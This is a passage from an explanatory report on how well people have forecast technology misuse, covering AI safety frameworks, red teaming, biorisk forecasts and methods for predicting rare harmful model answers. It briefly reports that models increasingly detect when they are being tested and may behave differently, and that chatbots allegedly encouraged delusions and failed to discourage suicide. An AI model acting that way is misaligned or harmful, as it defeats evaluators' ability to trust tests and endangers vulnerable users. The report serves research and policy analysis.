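By February 2023, only three of the eight predictions had clearly come true, those about cloned voices, fake videos of leaders, and state surveillance, for a precision of 38%. By December 2026, the predictions about phishing and automated hacking had also come true, raising precision to 63%. Counting the half-right predictions about software flaws and propaganda as correct would raise it to 88%, close to the 84% in Project 2020's self-assessment. These eight predictions were selected from 19, so the percentages apply only to the table, not the whole report.

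A forecaster who simply assumed that current practices would continue would also have been right about surveillance, because police in Xinjiang, in western China, were already using software to pick out people for investigation when Brundage and colleagues published their report. Their predictions about voice cloning and automated hacking deserve much more credit, because they knew of no criminal who had used either.

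Most forecasts that got the date wrong were too early. The misuse they described depended on models that could write and program reliably, and these became widely available only around the time of the deadline. GPT-2 is the clearest case. Predicting a danger too early is less serious than missing it, but people who heard in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and then saw little misuse, had a reason to discount the next warning.

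Forecasters also misranked harms because they gave most weight to elections and public trust, while the most frequent victims were people who lost money or whose faces appeared in pornography. AI developers have misranked harms in a different way. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. Like the researchers who wrote impact statements for their conferences, developers could name problems such as bias when prompted.

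Rao and colleagues compared the developers' warnings with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 incidents in a public database. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents, but both developers and researchers gave them too little attention. The database relies on news reports, which cover striking crimes more than dull failures, so the real gap may be smaller. Huwyler (2025) later found a similar pattern in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, classing 61% of 133 incidents as misuse. That figure is rough, because the paper elsewhere gives a different period and lists unreliable outputs and bias as the most common problems.

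### What the forecasts left out

When forecasts missed a kind of misuse, it was mostly exploitative use by companies. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) defined malicious use as an attempt to compromise someone's security, and a note excluded corporate control of AI and the concentration of data from the report's scope. The four malicious uses of GPT-2 that OpenAI listed in 2019 were all things that outsiders might do with the model.

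The organisers of the London workshop did not have that excuse, because they told participants that an act did not have to be illegal to count as a crime. But nearly all the crimes on the workshop's list are committed by criminals, terrorists or vandals. The closest the list came to exploitation by established companies was a reference to Western technology firms that supplied apps for enforcing social norms in repressive societies. The organisers filed this under stalking, in the lowest group.

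Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, are the most serious omission. Character.AI, a company once worth more than $1 billion, offered them to the public, including many teenagers. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used them and announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

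General-purpose chatbots have drawn similar complaints. Two days later, eight American states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe for children when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

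Whether this is exploitation depends on the harm. No company gains from a child's death, and any of them would remove that danger if it cost nothing, so the deaths are more like the results of a defect. Emotional dependence is different, because a lonely teenager who can't stop talking to a chatbot is also a customer who keeps coming back. A company that knew this and encouraged the dependence would be benefiting from harm to the teenager, even if it broke no law.

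Forecasters in 2018 could have foreseen that companies would sell conversations with chatbots as a product. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a simple chatbot called ELIZA and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. Brundage and colleagues had predicted that chatbots would gain people's trust through long conversations, but they assumed that a criminal would be behind the chatbot and did not consider a company selling the conversations.

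Character.AI's bankruptcy also meant that the records of those conversations could pass to a new owner. TechSpot reported in November 2026 that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. OTA had warned about this trade in personal records in 1981. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the sale will include users' data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

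## Which methods caught harms early, and which AI developers now use

In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment adapted a consultant's list that put outsiders last among the threats to computers. Four years later it worked out how a few people with rifles could black out a region. It did both studies for Congress under the same rules. For the computer study, the staff relied heavily on what experts thought had caused past losses, while for the study of the power grid they started from the equipment and asked what an attacker could do to it. This suggests that a study's method may matter more than the institution that runs it, although sabotage may also be easier to foresee than computer crime.

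### Six methods and how they fail

In an expert panel, an organiser picks specialists, asks them a question and combines their answers. In a Delphi study, the specialists answer a questionnaire separately, usually without knowing who gave which answer. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the specialists revise their own, repeating this until the answers settle. A panel is quick and can pool the knowledge of people who seldom meet, such as cryptographers and fraud investigators. Anonymous rounds also keep a famous member from swaying the rest. But the rounds can make answers converge without making them more accurate, and they can't help much if the members all learned from the same cases, as most of OTA's advisers on computer crime had.

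Scenario writers choose a date and list the technologies they expect people to have by then. They invent someone who would profit from a crime, follow that person through it step by step, and look for points where someone could have stopped it. This can help them identify crimes that have no precedent. Andrews distinguishes forecasting, which attaches a date to a likely future, from foresight, which helps people prepare for several plausible futures. Scenarios are a form of foresight. They can mislead because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. Writers also tend to invent the kinds of criminals and victims they already have in mind.

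A vulnerability analysis examines the parts of a system for weak points, first one at a time and then in combination, as OTA did with the power grid. The method can identify a means of attack before anyone has used it, but it does not estimate how likely anyone is to use it. It also misses harm to people outside the system, which is why OTA's lists of computer threats left out fraud against the public.

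A red team goes further and carries out the attack. The system's owner sets a target and some rules, the team tries to break in, and the owner fixes whatever let them in before they try again. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt to the system it is attacking. But the results depend on who is on the team, as they did with the Air Force's tiger teams. Bengio and colleagues add that the instructions, the tools and the number of rounds matter. Researchers doubt that a second team would reliably find the same flaws.

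Assessors who consult likely victims first identify who would be within an abuser's reach. They ask those people, or the shelters and unions that help them, how potential victims are already mistreated. They then show them the new product and ask what an abusive partner or employer would do with it. This can reveal misuse by people who are entitled to use the device, but it works badly when the technology is so new that it has no victims yet.

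Monitoring early incidents requires no forecast. It involves collecting reports of harm in a common format, grouping similar ones, tracking which groups are growing, and warning whoever can act. Andrews points out that such reactive tools rest on evidence and are less likely to waste money on trivial concerns. However, they work only after someone has been harmed, which may be acceptable for a new kind of spam but is a poor way to guard against a biological weapon.

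### A statistical comparison

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker whose researcher checked Kahn and Wiener's confidence, also commissioned a comparison of forecasting methods, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts for ten or more years ahead from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including Kahn and Wiener's book. The team could verify 435 of the forecasts and analysed 423 after removing 12 outliers, all failed forecasts.

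A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecasters gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. The team calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time.

| Method | Successes | Success rate |
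|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 78 | 49% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 36 | 42% |
| Models | 41 of 107 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 128 | 31% |
| Random guess | | 21% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 58 | 17% |

Quantitative trend analysis, which extends a line of past figures into the future, did better than scenarios and expert opinion, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Its smaller lead over models and qualitative trends may have been due to chance. For predicted events that did happen, experts missed the date by ten years on average, compared with about five for quantitative trends.

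Expert opinion scored lower than a random guess, so the results don't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beats guessing. The statistical test could only detect a method that was clearly worse than guessing, and its failure to show that experts were worse is not evidence that they were better.

The experts' low score is also weak evidence against experts in general, because 60 of their 61 verified forecasts came from one RAND report of 1964. Some of that report's forecasts were odd, such as the prediction that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Forecasts in the three documents that used quantitative trends succeeded 68%, 43% and 20% of the time, so the subject or the authors may have mattered as much as the method.

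The 30% rule allowed an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, which may be why longer-range forecasts were not less accurate. Muehlhauser wrote in a piece published by Open Philanthropy that he did not find the random-guess baseline convincing and that the results were difficult to learn from. A harder test would have compared each forecast with a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people at the time.

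None of the study's six subjects was crime or security. Trend analysis needs past data, which doesn't exist for a new misuse. It could still help predict the conditions that make a misuse possible, such as the price of a GPS tracker or the number of people who can access an office's computers.

Other research suggests that experts' accuracy depends on how they are consulted and what they are asked to predict. Mullins cites the forecasting scholar J. S. Armstrong, who found that experts who forecast together do markedly worse than the average of experts who answer separately. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Weapons programmes are closer to misuse than most of Mullins's subjects,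 so specialists may be better at anticipating misuse than the 17% implies.

### The methods and the historical cases

| Method | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert conference | Asilomar, 1975 | Scientists debated accidents and left out weapons |
| Expert panel | OTA on computer crime, 1986 | The ranking was out of date by about 1998 |
| Ranking by workshop | London, 2019 | Participants put cloned voices first and stalking in the lowest group |
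| Scenario writing | Project 2020, 2013 | The team foresaw attacks on connected cars but missed ransomware |
| Scenario writing | Oxford report, 2018 | The report anticipated voice fraud but not harm from companion chatbots |
| Vulnerability analysis | OTA on electronic mail, 1985 | Congress closed some of the gaps within a year |
| Vulnerability analysis | OTA on the power grid, 1990 | OTA named the means and target 23 years before Metcalf |
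| Test attack | Multics, 1974 | Two officers demonstrated the method 46 years before SolarWinds |
| Test attack | Young and Yung, 1996 | They built the program 17 years before CryptoLocker |
| Consultation of victims | Hidden trackers, 2005 | Advocates recognised the pattern 16 years before the AirTag |
| Monitoring of incidents | GPT-3, 2022 | OpenAI found that it had prepared for the wrong misuse |

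Vulnerability analysis and test attacks look best in these cases, but a few chosen cases are not enough to rank the methods. People remember Young and Yung because they were right, and nobody has counted the test attacks that led to nothing. A method could also have a perfect record by chance. Suppose six equally good methods each catch a misuse half the time, and someone picks three cases for each. The probability that at least one method catches all three of its cases is about 55% (1 − 0.875^6).

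Some assessments also combined methods. OTA's grid study used expert advisers and a workshop as well as a list of weak points, and the Oxford report used both scenarios and expert discussion. Either might have produced different results with only one method.

In these cases, the methods supplied different parts of a warning. Vulnerability analysis and test attacks showed how an attack could be carried out. Victims' advocates knew who the attackers and victims were, and OpenAI's monitoring gave a rough idea of which misuses were common. None of the methods gave a reliable date for when the harm would occur.

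### How AI developers anticipate misuse

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, now combine several of these methods and repeat them as their models improve, whereas OTA usually studied a technology once. Repetition makes sense because, as Riebe, Schmid and Reuter explain in *Creative Uses of IT*, harmful uses are hard to assess in basic research and become easier to assess as a technology develops. They quote a 2012 recommendation to make assessment part of the development cycle, so that assessors can take in new information.

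Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The details differ, but the usual procedure has five steps:

1. Staff write threat models, which describe who might use an AI model to do harm, and how.
2. They turn each threat model into a threshold, a level of ability at which the AI would make that harm much easier.
3. They test the AI against the threshold, using sets of questions, practical tasks and red teams.
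4. If it reaches the threshold, or they can't rule that out, they add safeguards or hold back the release.
5. After release, they watch for misuse and repair the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The threshold specifies an actor, a means and a scale, and most old warnings did not specify all three. The planned safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. Meta's framework makes stronger written commitments, which are not to release a model in its "high" risk category and to stop developing one in its "critical" category.

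Under these rules, several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The risk was uncertain, but the precaution inconvenienced few customers because most never ask about viruses.

One of the tests behind such decisions is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Good troubleshooting helps attackers as much as honest researchers, so a high score means that the model could be useful to an attacker, not that anyone has used it that way.

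Government institutes run their own tests. In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release for biological knowledge, hacking skill and software development ability. Outside testers can notice things that a company's staff miss, but they often have less access to the model. The institutes also depended on the companies' agreement, much as OTA depended on agencies to answer its questionnaires.

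The newest practice is publishing threat reports, a form of incident monitoring. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). The cases include fake dating apps and systems for identifying dissidents. Anthropic says it used each case to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

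Such reports give other developers and the police specific methods to look for, much sooner than a two-year study could. They don't show how common each misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical. The areas covered also reflect the company's interests. They include distillation, which mainly harms the developer whose model is copied, but not the harm that a developer's own products do to its customers.

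### Old weaknesses in the new methods

AI developers sell the technology they assess, and they largely decide which dangers their frameworks cover. A congressional committee could also leave a danger out of OTA's remit, but it did not sell the technology. Anthropic limits its scaling policy to the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence, and handles others through its usage policy and separate research. Its first risk report under the current policy, in February 2026, concentrated on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks".

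The next report, in August, left cyberattacks out of its core threat models. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the omission odd, though they understood the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. OpenAI treats cyberattacks as a core risk. It slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

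Outside scrutiny could correct the scope, but there is little of it. The trust that helps govern Anthropic may request an external review of a risk report, but thezvi noted that it had not requested one in August. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the reports as more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

AI developers' safety frameworks give less attention to frequent and novel misuses than to catastrophic ones. Bengio and colleagues list the main risks in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. All six include biological weapons and cyberattacks in some form, though Anthropic was still assessing cyberattacks. None lists fraud, sexual deepfakes or emotional dependence on a chatbot, which have harmed many more people so far. Companies forbid fraud and sexual abuse in their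 terms of use, and stricter procedures for rarer, deadlier dangers are reasonable. But unless a company writes a test for emotional dependence, it has no rule that would make it delay a model for causing it.

A good threat model doesn't help where nobody applies it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the company's biological filters had been missing from contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic had foreseen the misuse and built the filters, but left them off for a group within its own operation.

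Tests also become less useful once most models score near the top, because they no longer reveal which model is more dangerous. Axios noted that in the August report, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased system called Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, which makes a good result harder to trust.

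Developers fall back on opinion when tests can no longer measure what their models can do. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that most of the relevant tests had reached their ceiling and that the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The review covered automated research rather than misuse, but a panel of 16 colleagues has the same weakness when judging either, because they share an employer and much of their evidence.

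Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This admission is honest, and leaving the tests open is better than keeping one that no longer works. But if a developer chooses the deciding test after building the model, outsiders can't easily tell whether the choice was fair or just convenient for the developer.

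### Expert forecasts of biological risk

Two lines of recent research can be used to check how well people forecast the dangers of AI. In the first, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Their paper, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked respondents to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose.

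The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. Participants then considered 13 things that AI might become able to do and estimated the risk again for each. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which most participants did not expect until after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports that o3 had already reached that level by April 2025. AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

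The experts were wrong by at least five years on a question in their own field. The risk estimates are much harder to check, because ten years without such an epidemic would barely help anyone choose between them. The chance of that happening is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%.

The survey was more useful for comparing precautions. Experts put the annual risk at 1.25% in a world where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus in a laboratory. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against users who try to trick them and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. These figures are opinions, but a legislator could have used them, unlike OTA's unranked options.

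A later study found the opposite error. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters beforehand how many novices would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

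| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices could be due to chance. The trial is weak evidence about the much stronger models that followed, but it is a fair test of the forecasters, who knew which models the novices would use. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. With only 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, the gap between them is uncertain.

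Forecasters therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help people with laboratory work. The historian Wise similarly found that forecasts from before 1940 were more accurate about technology than about its effects. The conditional estimates also look unstable. In the later survey, the median forecast for a major outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although AI had by then passed the test that earlier forecasters expected would raise it to 1.5%. The participants and the exact question had changed, so this is not a strict contradiction. After Parry and colleagues told the later participants the laboratory results, the median fell to 0.2% and opinions moved closer together.

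### Predicting rare harmful answers

The other line of research concerns what a model will do after release. A developer may test it on a thousand requests before the public sends it billions. If one request in a million produces a harmful answer, the developer will almost certainly see none in a thousand tests, but a billion requests will produce about a thousand.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small samples to estimate the risk that a model will give a harmful answer when it receives many more requests. A model's answers vary, so a request it refuses once might succeed on another attempt. They therefore estimated the probability that each request would draw out the harmful answer, rather than recording a refusal as safe. They found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so a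 line through the ten highest in the sample can be extended to a much larger number of requests.

Small probabilities add up:

chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the probability that one of the n requests gets a harmful answer. If 10,000 requests each have a one in 10,000 chance, the probability of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That is rough, but a developer can use it to distinguish a risk near one in a hundred from one near one in a million, which is enough to decide whether to delay a release. Across their tests of worst-case forecasts, the method underestimated the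 risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

OTA's studies of misuse lacked this kind of number, but the number covers only harmful answers that the developer has already thought to look for. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested predictions for at most a thousand times as many requests as they had sampled, and predictions for a popular chatbot would have to extrapolate much further. They also assumed that later requests would resemble the sample. That assumption fails when a criminal rewords a refused request, or when a customer finds a use for the model that nobody had thought of when the developer collected the sample.
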